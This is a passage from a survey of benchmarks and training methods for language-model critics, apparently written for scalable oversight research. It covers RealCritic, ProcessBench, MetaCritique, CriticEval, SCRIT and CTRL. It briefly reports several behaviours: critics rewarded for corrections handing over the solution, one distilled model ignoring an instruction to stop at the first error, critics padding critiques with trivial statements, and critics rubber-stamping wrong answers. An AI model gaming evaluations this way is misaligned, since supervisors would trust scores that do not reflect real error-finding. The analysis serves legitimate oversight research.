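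Tang and colleagues deliberately made the cross-critique cases difficult. They preferred wrong solutions from strong models, which contain enough reasoning to criticise, and right solutions from weak models, whose working is often muddled. In one example, the question asks for the probability of getting fewer than two heads in three coin tosses. A strong model counts the outcomes with zero, one or two heads and answers 7/8. The critic has to recognise that "fewer than two" excludes two, so the answer is 1/2.

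The average accuracy over the eight data sets, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Solving directly | Self-critique | Cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Self-critique made five of the six models worse. Most corrected few of their wrong answers and changed more of their right answers to wrong ones. The largest losses came on multiple-choice questions, where Qwen2.5-72B-Math fell from 86.3% to 50.7% on one set. The wording of the critique prompt, which presents every item as a math problem, may have contributed to these losses.

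The exception was o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Tang and colleagues emphasize its 3.3-point gain, but all of that gain came from two data sets on which its first answers had scored unusually low. On one of them, College Math, it began at 20.1%, while the other five models began between 40% and 46%. Across the remaining six data sets, self-critique lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.9 points. Perhaps o1-mini's first answers had lost marks for their format, and the critique prompt's stricter format fixed this.

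More rounds of critique seldom helped. The gains of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5-72B-Math shrank steadily, those of Qwen2.5-72B stayed about the same, and o1-mini kept its lead.

### Correcting a solution or solving the problem again

A model can score well on RealCritic by ignoring the solution it was given and solving the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues worded the prompt to discourage this. They also designed a check in which a second model looks for critics that solve the problem first, or that name an error but don't address it. Human reviewers found that 98 of 100 sampled critiques followed the required format, so the team left the check out of the standard procedure.

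Following the format does not prove that the critique produced the correction. A model could solve the problem itself, find where the supplied solution differs from its own, and write up the difference as a critique. The averages are consistent with this, since four of the six models scored higher when they solved the problems directly than when they corrected other models' work. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4o scored 84.6% in cross-critique, which RealCritic counts as a gain of 34.6 points over the baseline. It scored 94.9% when it solved the same kind of problem directly, so it would have done better by ignoring the supplied solutions.

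On the three hardest mathematics sets, all six models did better with a supplied solution than without one. But half of those solutions were already correct, so a critic that changed nothing would have scored about 50%, and the models scored only 41% to 57%. When Tang and colleagues gave three of the models only wrong solutions, they reached the right answer on 74% to 85% of the GSM8K problems and on fewer than 20% of the Olympiad problems.

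To show that correction helps, a study has to compare it with having the model solve the problem directly. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for a range of self-correction methods. The methods could raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but asking a model to reason step by step gave competitive accuracy with less computation.

A stricter design would pass the critique to a second model and measure whether that model's answers improve, as some teams do when they train critics. A critic could still include the whole solution in its critique. Scoring by correction also gives no credit to a critique that finds the error if the model then fails to fix it, even though a human supervisor might value that critique highly.

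### Finding the faulty step

A third kind of benchmark tests whether the critic can locate an error. The best-known is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Alibaba's Qwen team built without a university partner. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, most of them at competition level. The critic must identify the first faulty step or report that there is none. Only the first counts, because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2, the algebra that follows may be valid and still produce a wrong answer.

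One problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get 208, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), whose two sides have opposite signs, and arrives at 28 instead of 152. A critic gets credit only for pointing to the step that uses this identity.

ProcessBench also defines its F1 score better than CriticBench does. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. A critic that judged every solution flawed would score zero, because it would get none of the sound ones right.

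At the end of 2024, o1-mini scored 87.9, Alibaba's open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. Process reward models, which score each step without writing a critique, did worse. The best of them, trained on human labels for each step, scored 56.5. These scores are a poor guide to the models of 2026, but the benchmark is still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests several process reward models on it and again finds that the best overall result comes from a model trained on large numbers of step labels.

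ProcessBench also exposed a weakness in every score based on final answers. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found faulty steps in 3.5% on school problems, 32.2% on one Olympiad set and 51.8% on another. A critic that correctly objected to such a step would lose marks on a benchmark that checked only the final answer, and in RealCritic it would score no higher than a critic that found no fault.

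Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 made the critic's task harder because they write pages of reasoning with false starts and self-corrections. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 examples. Most of the team worked at Alibaba, and one member was from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The average example has 16 sections, and the critic must list every faulty one. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an F1 of 40.8. On average it found a little over half of the faulty sections, but most of the sections it flagged contained no error.

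On this benchmark o1-mini scored only 19.9, near the bottom, after leading on ProcessBench. This may be because ProcessBench counts only the first error while this benchmark counts all of them, which penalizes a critic that stops after finding one.

He and colleagues found self-critique weak too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when critiquing its own reasoning than when critiquing that of other models. Most critics were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting strategy errors, where the whole approach is mistaken. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. This is unhelpful for a supervisor, who can check arithmetic with a calculator but may not know which approach is right.

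Newer benchmarks extend the method to other material. CodeCriticBench tests critiques of code, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The strongest model it tested, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, judged 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error only 65.8% of the time. The paper suggests that one early mistake causes many later ones, which are easier to notice than the original mistake.

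*MMPCBench* (2026) tests models on flawed questions rather than flawed answers, but its scoring would also expose a critique that had the right verdict and no substance. It scores separately whether a model noticed the flaw, how well it explained the cause and how useful its response was. A script cannot score the last two, so a panel of three commercial models does. On a sample of 180 cases, the panel agreed with human annotators 78% of the time.

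### The need for an answer key

CriticBench, RealCritic, ProcessBench and DeltaBench all need ground truth, even though the critic does not see it. They therefore cover only questions that someone has already answered, and the answer key may still be wrong. Lin and colleagues found a group of questions about the anniversary of a couple who married on January 2, 1958. For the fifth anniversary, the key gave 1961, and the correct year, 1963, was not among the options.

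Labels for individual steps are scarcer than answer keys. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which trains a model to criticise its own reasoning as it goes, had no human labels for the steps and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge them. To test this judge, the researchers compared its verdicts on whole answers with the known results and found about 90% agreement. This is somewhat reassuring, but a judge can assess an answer correctly while misjudging its steps, as the students who read the critiques for RealCritic found.

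For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and asked them only to find the first error in a written solution. When the annotators were unsure how to solve a problem, they hesitated and worked more slowly and less accurately. The team then gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the cases, nearly all because no three of up to five experts agreed on where the first error was.

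## Scoring the text of a critique

A script can check a verdict or a corrected answer, but not whether the statements in a critique are true or whether the critique names the faults that matter. Tang and colleagues found that critics often reach the right verdict without a sound analysis, so the text itself has to be assessed. Two Chinese benchmarks from 2024 did this by using GPT-4 to compare each critique with a reference critique, which serves as the standard.

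### MetaCritique

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, treat a critique as a list of claims. The team came from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several partners, and some of its members had also built Auto-J. Their method, MetaCritique, has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the question (the reference answer) and its own critique of the answer under review (the reference critique).
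2. GPT-4 splits both critiques, the reference and the one to be scored, into atomic statements, the smallest pieces that make sense on their own.
3. It decides whether each statement in the scored critique is true, with the question and both answers in view. The share of true statements is the precision.
4. It decides whether the scored critique contains or implies each statement in the reference critique. The share it covers is the recall.
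5. F1 combines the two, as in CriticBench, and is the final score.

Suppose a critique makes eight statements, of which six are true, and covers three of the seven points in the reference:

precision = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

recall = 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.43 ÷ (0.75 + 0.43) ≈ 0.55

Precision falls when a critic invents faults, and recall falls when it overlooks them. Because every statement counts the same, a critique can approve a wrong answer and still score fairly well. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model is told that Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and is asked which one. It wrongly answers Kevin. The chat model Vicuna-33B then writes a critique that calls this answer correct and asks for a clearer justification. Five of the critique's seven statements are true, including that Nick is injured and confined to bed,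 and it covers two of the five reference points. Its F1 is therefore 20/39, or 0.51 (the paper prints 10/39, apparently a slip), only slightly below the average of 0.58 for the human-written critiques in the study.

A critic could also raise its precision by padding its critique with true but trivial remarks, such as restatements of the question. A critique with one true statement and one false one has a precision of 50%, and adding six such remarks raises it to 87.5%.

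### How closely MetaCritique matches people

The team tested the method on 100 question-and-answer pairs from an earlier data set called Shepherd, covering question answering, reasoning, summarisation and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Each pair came with one critique by a person and two by language models, making 300 critiques in total. Every answer contained a flaw, so the test could not measure how well the score detects critics that find fault with correct answers.

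Two postgraduate students labelled the statements in place of GPT-4, and a third checked their work. GPT-4 matched the final labels on 88% to 89% of the decisions about truth and 85% to 87% of those about coverage. Another student, who labelled a random sample of 100 statements, matched the final labels on 85% to 90%. GPT-4 was therefore about as reliable as one student at this narrow task. When it had to work out the reference answer and check the statement in a single step, its accuracy in judging truth on critiques by language models fell from 88.0% to 81.5%.

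MetaCritique's scores also correlated closely with human ones, at 0.84 for critiques written by people and 0.89 for those written by models. When GPT-4 simply rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39. This comparison favours MetaCritique, because the human scores came from applying its own formula to students' labels. The human scores and MetaCritique's also relied on the same GPT-4 references and lists of statements. The result confirms that GPT-4 can replace a student as a labeller, but it doesn't show whether people who read whole critiques would rank them in the same order.

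In a more independent test, GPT-4 revised answers using each of the competing critiques, and both GPT-4 and human judges compared the revisions. The judges tended to prefer the revision based on the critique with the higher MetaCritique score. Some of this advantage may arise because GPT-4 both wrote the references and revised the answers, so a high score could partly identify critiques that match GPT-4's own assessments.

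GPT-4's influence also complicates the ranking of critics. Auto-J came first with an F1 of 71.1, ahead of GPT-3.5 (68.7), UltraCM (67.8) and human annotators (64.0). The annotators had the highest precision, 83.2% against Auto-J's 76.4%, but covered only 60.7% of the reference points, while Auto-J covered 70.7%. Both Auto-J and UltraCM had learned from GPT-4's critiques, so they would be likely to raise the same points as GPT-4. The annotators also wrote less, averaging 3.3 statements per critique against 7.0 in the references, perhaps because they stopped once they had found the decisive fault.

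The reference critiques are probably good for questions of this kind, since two human raters gave them an average score of 6.56 out of 7. But the prompt for writing them did not include a correct answer. If GPT-4 overlooked a fault, a critic that found it would not score higher on recall.

### CriticEval

Lan and colleagues had people revise the reference critiques for their benchmark, CriticEval. It has nine tasks: translation, summarisation, question answering, general chat, avoiding harmful content, mathematics solved in words, mathematics solved by writing a program, coding with the results of running the code, and coding without them. It measures how well a model gives feedback on one answer, compares two answers, corrects an answer, and rates someone else's feedback.

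CriticEval compares any numerical score or preference in a critique with human scores and labels. GPT-4 rates the text from 1 to 10, using the reference critique as an example of an 8. In one case, a user asks for cool music from the 1920s, and the answer suggests "In the Mood" and a "King of the Jazz Band". The reference critique points out that Glenn Miller recorded the first in 1939 and that the second is not a recognisable title. A critique by Qwen-72B accepts both titles and asks for more context and examples. GPT-4 gave it a 2. Qwen-72B's critique sounds helpful, and without the reference, a judge would have needed to know the recording date to see what was wrong with it.

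The benchmark contains 3,608 written critiques that GPT-4 drafted and people revised. Writing them all from scratch would have taken about 1,350 hours and cost $28,864 at Shepherd's rate of eight dollars per critique. The benchmark also used drafts because, in a trial, people who wrote critiques unaided sometimes overlooked obvious or severe faults.

Lan and colleagues concede that GPT-4's drafts influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks. The average revision rate was 25% for feedback, 35% for comparisons and 48% for corrections. GPT-4 therefore helped shape the standard, scored critiques against it, and was itself one of the models scored. It came first for feedback with 7.84, compared with 6.03 for InternLM2-20B, an open model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and 5.21 for GPT-3.5. The lead is probably real, though GPT-4's overlapping roles may exaggerate it. The ranking is now out of date,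 and the experiments on the effect of references are of more lasting interest.

### What a reference adds

To find out whether GPT-4 could be trusted to rate critiques, the team had three experts rate critiques by four models and compared GPT-4's ratings with theirs. They repeated the test without reference critiques. The figures are rank correlations, multiplied by 100:

| Rater | With reference | Without reference |
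|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 79.03 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.18 | 47.26 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 38.97 | 22.35 |
| Claude Instant | 36.88 | 19.88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.28 | 16.38 |

GPT-4's score fell by nearly 19 points without the references, and even with them it was still well below the human score. GPT-4 came closer to people when it rated comparisons (70.27, against 76.55 for people) and corrections (82.10 against 87.04), which suggests that feedback on a single answer is the hardest kind of critique to rate.

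One case shows both a benefit and a possible drawback of using a reference. A user asks for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and the model responds with an endlessly repeating list of vegetables and dried fruit. The one-sentence critique states that the recipe is missing. GPT-4 gave it an 8 without a reference and a 2 with one. The reference also noted that the ingredients were wrong, the list was repetitive and the instructions were missing. An 8 is clearly too generous, but a 2 seems harsh for a critique that is true and names the main fault. Qwen-72B got the same score for missing the errors about the music.

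GPT-3.5 gained less than a point from the references, so a weak judge may be unable to use a good reference. In Sun and colleagues' study, though, the same model decided correctly about 81% of the time whether a critique covered a given point in the reference. The two measures differ, but the likely explanation is that matching one statement at a time is much easier than rating a whole critique. A weak judge with a good reference would therefore do better working through a checklist than giving an overall mark.

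The average correlation with human ratings across all the models was lower still, at 23 on mathematics and code and 3, or almost no correlation, on the five language tasks. The models were also worse at rating critiques than at rating answers, which is relevant to the later experiments in which people or models criticise critiques.

### Feedback that gives the answer away

CriticEval also measured whether feedback helps a model correct its answers. On mathematics and code, where the team could check the result, corrections succeeded in 43.66% of cases with human-annotated feedback, 13.01% with the model's own feedback and 14.44% with none. On the language tasks, the corrected answers scored 7.12 out of ten with human-annotated feedback, 5.48 with the model's own and 5.16 with none.

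A model's own feedback helped slightly on language tasks but not on mathematics and code. Lan and colleagues suggest that it might even do harm there, though a difference of 1.4 points is weak evidence. They had also picked mathematics and coding questions that some models with 70 billion parameters could not answer, so models of that size or smaller were unlikely to correct many of these answers unaided.

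The 29-point gain from annotated feedback is harder to interpret. Because GPT-4 had trouble criticising answers to these questions, the team gave it the correct solutions when it wrote the drafts, then told annotators to delete any direct mention of those solutions. But feedback can still give away an answer without mentioning the solution it came from. In the notebook example at the start, the useful critique includes the instruction to subtract 7.20 from 36 to get 28.80, and a model could copy that number without identifying its mistake.

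Another experiment gives some support to this suspicion. Two models revised answers to mathematics and coding questions with feedback from three sources:

| Source of feedback | Score of the feedback (out of 10) | Corrected by InternLM2-20B (%) | Corrected by Llama-2-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 2.24 | 7.15 | 5.33 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5.01 | 10.33 | 12.47 |
| Human-annotated | 8.00 | 50.50 | 42.34 |

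The 5.01 is the average of the paper's results for the four tasks. The paper's table for this experiment gives 7.53, which is inconsistent with those results. The scoring rules set the references' score at 8.00, so that number is not a measurement.

Lan and colleagues conclude that better feedback leads to better corrections, and the order of the rows is consistent with this. But the feedback score rises by about the same amount at each of the two steps, while InternLM2-20B's success rate rises by 3 points at the first and 40 at the second. Leaked solutions would produce a jump like this, and so would a threshold effect, if feedback on a calculation or a program is useless until it identifies the exact error.

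The annotated feedback cannot have fully leaked the answers, because even with it, InternLM2-20B failed half of its corrections and GPT-4 failed 30%. A cleaner test would include one group of models told only where the error is and another shown only the correct answer. Without these groups, the 43.66% is best read as an upper estimate of how much good criticism alone can help these models.

### Good answers and small critics

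Lan and colleagues also report that better answers are harder to criticise. People sorted the errors into obvious, complex and subtle ones. The share of obvious errors fell from 75% in low-quality answers to 20% in high-quality ones, while the share of subtle errors rose from 9% to 48%. If stronger models mostly make subtle errors, critics will be weakest on those models' answers, where supervisors most need their help.

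Average feedback scores fell only slightly as answer quality rose, from 5.14 for low-quality answers to 4.76 for medium-quality and 4.66 for high-quality ones. All ten commercial models scored lower on high-quality answers than on low-quality ones, but 12 of the 23 open models scored higher. Weak critics may praise most answers, which lowers their scores less when the answers have few flaws. Vicuna-33B, for example, scored 3.37 on low-quality answers and 4.79 on fully correct ones.

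Some better critics had the opposite problem and did worse on correct answers. GPT-4 scored 8.39 on low-quality answers and 6.07 on correct ones, while Auto-J scored 4.87 and 3.10. This is consistent with the salmon recipe example, where Auto-J listed faults that the answer did not have.

*MM-CRITIC* (2025), a later benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, also fixes the score of its reference critiques at 8, but it finds a different pattern, in which critique scores are lowest for medium-quality answers. Its judge, GPT-4.1, tended to give higher scores to longer critiques. Lan and colleagues had found almost no relation between length and score in CriticEval, which they credited to their concise references. References evidently do not prevent length bias with every judge and every kind of material.

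The claim about small critics needs more caution. According to Lan and colleagues, models with 13 billion parameters that had trained on critiques significantly outperformed the chat model Llama-2-70B at feedback. These are the results on the test set:

| Model | Correlation of its ratings with human ones | Written feedback (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J-13B | 36.05 | 4.21 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.79 | 4.12 |
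| UltraCM-13B | 21.51 | 4.12 |
| TigerScore-13B | 17.87 | 3.31 |

Only Auto-J beat the larger Llama-2-70B on both measures, and its lead in written feedback was less than a tenth of a point. UltraCM tied with Llama-2-70B in written feedback but was far behind in rating. TigerScore did worse on both measures, and worse even than the ordinary 13-billion-parameter chat model. On the development set, a separate group of items, Llama-2-70B scored only 2.70, and both Auto-J and UltraCM beat it easily. The advantage of training on critiques therefore depends heavily on the training data and the test items.

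### How critiques fail

Annotators also sorted the faults in the models' critiques. Six types apply to feedback on an answer. The examples here use the notebook question, where the model gave the discount of 7.20 yuan instead of the price:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Misses an error | "The calculation is correct." |
| Gives no useful suggestion | "7.20 yuan is the wrong price." |
| Calls correct content wrong | "12 × 3 is not 36." |
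| Contains an error of its own | "The shop's discount is 30%." |
| Is correct but too complex | A page of algebra to show that a discount lowers a price |
| Is repetitive or irrelevant | "The answer should describe the notebooks." |

All six can occur in comparisons, where a critic may also prefer the wrong answer or describe both answers without really comparing them. A correction can fail to use the feedback, contain new errors, or improve the answer without matching the reference. There are twelve categories in total, including one for everything else.

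The most common failures in feedback were missed errors and missing or poor suggestions. Both led to low scores, as did false statements. In comparisons, the critics' most common failure was not comparing the answers effectively.

Errors that a critique misses are especially hard for a supervisor to catch. If a critique claims that 12 × 3 is not 36, the supervisor can check the arithmetic, but a critique that leaves out the real fault offers nothing to check. Likewise, a judge scoring a critique can check whether each statement is true, but to count omissions it needs a list of what the critique should have contained.

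### When nobody can write the reference

For everyday questions, GPT-4 or a paid annotator can supply that list. For a proof that no available expert can follow, there may be no one to write it, and an expert who could write a complete reference critique would have little need for the critic. References are still useful for testing a critic on problems that people have already solved, but those scores cannot confirm that its performance carries over to unsolved ones.

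References also cause problems when a critic is better than the person or model that wrote them. Under MetaCritique, a valid point missing from the reference adds nothing to recall, and it helps precision only if GPT-4 identifies it as true. CriticEval allows GPT-4 to give more than 8 to a critique that beats the reference, but only if GPT-4 detects that it is better. Lan and colleagues plan to replace their references with critiques by newer models whenever those are better, but someone would have to decide which is better without a trusted reference.

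Some newer scoring rules are stricter about extra points. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to turn written human feedback into a checklist of three to seven items. GPT-5.5 also extracts the claims from a model's critique, and each claim can match at most one item. The score is

F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (claims in the critique + items on the checklist)

With eight claims, seven items and three full matches, this gives 6 ÷ 15 = 0.40, while the similar critique in the MetaCritique example scored 0.55. Every unmatched claim lowers the score, which discourages padding but also penalizes a critic for finding a real fault that the human reviewer missed.

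*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, provides the best direct measurement of how much worse judges do without references. In critiques of answer pairs, it found that even strong models often picked the right answer for poor reasons. In one example, a judge chose the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution because of its structure and called both factually correct. The human reviewer preferred the same answer because the other contained historical inaccuracies.

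The team labelled 49 critiques as sound or unsound and tested two ways of telling them apart. In the first, a model judged the critique directly. In the second, it extracted the main arguments from the critique and from a human one, leaving out minor complaints, and measured how much they overlapped. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time without the human critique and 92% with it. GPT-5 mini went from 49% to 86%, and GPT-4o mini from 27% to 73%. The sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps. The weaker judges gained the most, unlike GPT-3.5 in CriticEval, which again suggests that references help a weak judge when its task is to match points. Focusing on the main arguments also reduces MetaCritique's problem with trivial statements.

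Because human critiques are expensive, Wang and colleagues also trained a model, MetaRM, to score critiques without a human one for comparison. It learns from examples that do have human critiques, using the measured overlap as its target, and predicts the score for new examples from the question, the two answers and the critique being scored. New examples therefore need no human critique, but the standard still comes from people who could judge the training examples. The team warns that MetaRM may not match full human supervision on data unlike its training data. A version that the team did not keep updating also became less accurate as the critic changed during training.

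Another way to avoid reference critiques is to score the answer that a critique leads to, as RealCritic does. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), the model that wrote the original answer, rather than the critic, revises it after reading the critique, and the quality of the revision determines the critique's score. A valid point that the original author missed can now earn credit if the revised answer is better. But someone still has to judge the revised answer, which is no easier than judging the first one when the question is beyond the supervisor's knowledge.

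## Training critics without a stronger teacher

If critics can learn only by copying a stronger model, no critic can be trained for the strongest model, whose answers people are least able to check. Since 2025, several Chinese teams have looked for a training signal that does not come from a better critic. Most reward correction success, which RealCritic measures by checking whether the answer rewritten after a critique is correct. Training on this signal still requires an answer key or a program test, which a supervisor may not have.

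### SCRIT

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, set out to improve Qwen2.5-72B using only critiques that it wrote itself. The team overlaps heavily with RealCritic's and again combines researchers in Shenzhen with Alibaba's Qwen team. Their method, SCRIT, has five steps:

1. The team took mathematics problems from a public collection whose own answers were unreliable. A specialised model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, solved them with software tools, and a Qwen reward model scored the solutions. Answers that scored above a threshold became the key, which left 452,000 problems.
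2. Seven models each solved every problem once. The team kept problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, and ended up with 665,000 solutions, half of them right.
3. Qwen2.5-72B received a problem, a solution to criticise and, as a reference, another solution with the right answer. It summed up the concepts and pitfalls in the reference, checked the other solution step by step up to the first error, gave a verdict and wrote a correction.
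4. The same model then checked the corrected solution without the reference. If it found an error, the team discarded the critique. About 51% survived.
5. Qwen2.5-72B trained on 170,000 of these critiques. The training input left out the reference, so the model had to learn to criticise without one.

The reference is meant to prevent what the team calls rubber-stamping, because without it Qwen2.5-72B often approved wrong steps. The filter in step 4 also checks without a reference, so it probably lets some bad corrections through. Even so, removing the filter lowered the error-finding score from 40.2 to 37.2 in a trial with 10,000 training examples. The filter also skewed the data towards easy problems, passing 92% of the critiques on one set of school problems but only 27% on Olympiad problems.

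These are the shares of questions, in percent, on which the critic's corrected answer was right, averaged over RealCritic's eight data sets:

| Solutions under review | Qwen2.5-72B | After SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions only | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Half right, half wrong | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B's own | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |

Much of the improvement was on one data set, MMLU-STEM, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. Without it, the gains would be 8.4 points on wrong solutions, 1.8 on the mixed set and 0.2 on the model's own solutions. On the mixed version of MMLU-STEM, the untrained model had scored 42.1%, less than it would have scored by leaving every solution unchanged, so SCRIT may partly have taught it to handle the format. The gain on wrong solutions is broad and looks real, but the gain in self-critique is doubtful, particularly since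 RealCritic had measured the same model at 64.0% when it simply solved the problems.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the critic could find the first faulty step. They changed ProcessBench's scoring to require a correct solution as well, because a critic can name the right step without understanding the mistake. In a handshake puzzle, for example, one critic found the faulty step but "corrected" the answer to 22, when the true number was 12. The scoring did allow the step the critic named to be off by one. The critic's average F1 rose from 37.8 to 45.0, while o1-mini scored 58.9.

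### How far SCRIT meets the oversight conditions

The paper's earlier title named scalable oversight, and Tang and colleagues still place SCRIT within that field because nobody has to supply ground-truth critiques. However, the method does need right answers. One of their own experiments measures how much these contribute. They trained the same model on critiques that it had written without a reference solution, using identical problems and solutions:

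| Training data | Corrected answers right (%) | Error-finding F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Critiques written without a reference | 55.1 | 38.7 |
| Critiques written with a reference | 58.3 | 45.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in finding errors therefore depended on the references. SCRIT meets the condition about ground truth when the trained critic is used, but not during training.

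The method also relies on a teacher for its answer key. Tang and colleagues describe it as free of external supervision, but a specialised mathematics model wrote the key and a reward model approved it. When people checked 100 problems, the key was right about 85% of the time, and the same procedure was about 75% accurate on standard benchmarks. Some of the reference solutions treated as correct must therefore have been wrong. The critic improved anyway, which is encouraging because a supervisor's information will often be imperfect too.

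SCRIT does not meet the other three conditions. Its closest test of a weaker supervisor has the model critique its own solutions, so the critic and the solver are equally strong, and the gain was smallest in this test. No person used the critiques to judge an answer. The team also did not train a model against the critic, although they suggest using its critiques in reinforcement learning as future work.

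### Rewarding a critic for successful corrections

SCRIT selects critiques and has the model imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the critic instead writes several critiques of the same answer, another model revises the answer after each one, and training makes the critiques that worked more likely. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to computer code. The team came from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance's Seed group, and called the method CTRL. Its objective is to choose the critic's parameters θ so as to maximise

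J(θ) = average of R(y), with c drawn from Q_θ(c | x, y′) and y drawn from π(y | x, y′, c)

Here x is the programming problem and y′ the first attempt. The critic Q_θ writes the critique c, and the generator π, which stays fixed, writes the revised program y. R(y) is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

A critique may succeed only because the problem is easy, so CTRL compares it with other critiques of the same attempt. The critic writes eight, and each one receives the value

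A = (R − average R of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight

If two of the eight revisions pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The two successful critiques get 1.73 each, and the other six get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every critique gets zero and the critic learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore concentrates on problems where the critique can make a difference, but it also skips those that the generator cannot solve with any of the critiques.

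Two other Chinese teams used reinforcement learning with different rewards. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, worked at Renmin University, with one author from Beijing Jiaotong University. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, worked at Fudan University and ByteDance Seed. The methods compare as follows:

| | CTRL | DeepCritic | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B versions |
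| Task | Code | Mathematics | Mainly mathematics |
| Source of the first critiques | The same model, shown test results | Qwen2.5-72B | A Qwen2.5-3B model |
| Reward | Revised program passes all tests | Critic names the first wrong step | Right verdict, then also a right revised answer |
| Ground truth | 18,820 problems with tests | 40,700 solutions with human step labels, or 14,200 labelled automatically | Answer keys |

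DeepCritic started with a stronger teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, which criticised each step of a solution, then criticised its own critique from another angle, and merged the two. The team kept about 4,500 solutions for which all the second-round verdicts matched human labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student to imitate the merged critiques of these solutions, then trained it further with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

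Yang and colleagues also tried to avoid using human step labels in the reinforcement learning stage. They cut a solution off after each step and had a 7-billion-parameter model finish it many times. They labelled a step as the first error if no continuation from that step or any later one reached the right answer, but most continuations from each earlier step did. This costs less than human labelling, but it still requires the correct final answer, and it may label a correct step as wrong merely because the model finishing the solutions is too weak.

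Averaged over six test sets, the student's F1 for finding the first error rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after imitation, about level with its teacher's 54.6. Further training raised it to 63.5 with automatic labels and 67.1 with human labels, compared with 58.2 for GPT-4o. This is better evidence that a student can surpass its teacher than the earlier judge models gave. But most of the advantage came from practice against known answers, so the result shows what a critic can gain from ground truth after it has learned what it can from its teacher.

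CTRL's own results are strongest on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. Its generator solved 7.88% of them at the first attempt. That rose to 8.36% after a critique from the untrained model, 10.67% after one from GPT-4o and 11.76% after one from the CTRL critic. Five rounds of CTRL critiques raised the rate to 16.24%. Xi and colleagues report that Critique-RL with the 7-billion-parameter model improved performance by 9.02% on tasks like those in training and by 5.70% on others.

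Both Xie and colleagues and Yang and colleagues present their critics as weaker models that can help stronger ones. CTRL's results with GPT-4o support this on only one of three benchmarks. On CodeContests, one CTRL critique raised GPT-4o's success rate from 20.61% to 23.03%, and five rounds raised it to 25.45%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, GPT-4o scored 33.39% after a CTRL critique, lower than the 35.36% it scored after a critique from the untrained version of the critic. On a third benchmark, made up of basic tasks, CTRL made almost no difference.

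DeepCritic's 7-billion-parameter critic raised a 72-billion-parameter model's score from 77.0% to 82.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Although smaller, the critic already found errors far more reliably than the larger model. Such a specialist is useful in practice, but the result is weaker evidence about whether a supervisor can improve a model that is better than it at both solving and checking.

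### Critics that hand over the solution

Rewarding a critic for successful corrections gives it an incentive to solve the problem itself and put the solution in the critique. Neither CTRL's objective nor Critique-RL's second stage distinguishes a leaked solution from good criticism.

Yang and colleagues saw this happen with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They told it to stop at the first wrong step, but it often continued to the end and gave the right answer. Its critiques raised a small generator's score from 74.0% to 80.0%, while DeepCritic's raised it only to 77.2%. They listed this model's results separately because the scores partly reflected its own problem-solving ability. DeepCritic's reward depends only on the verdict, so leaking a solution doesn't increase it.

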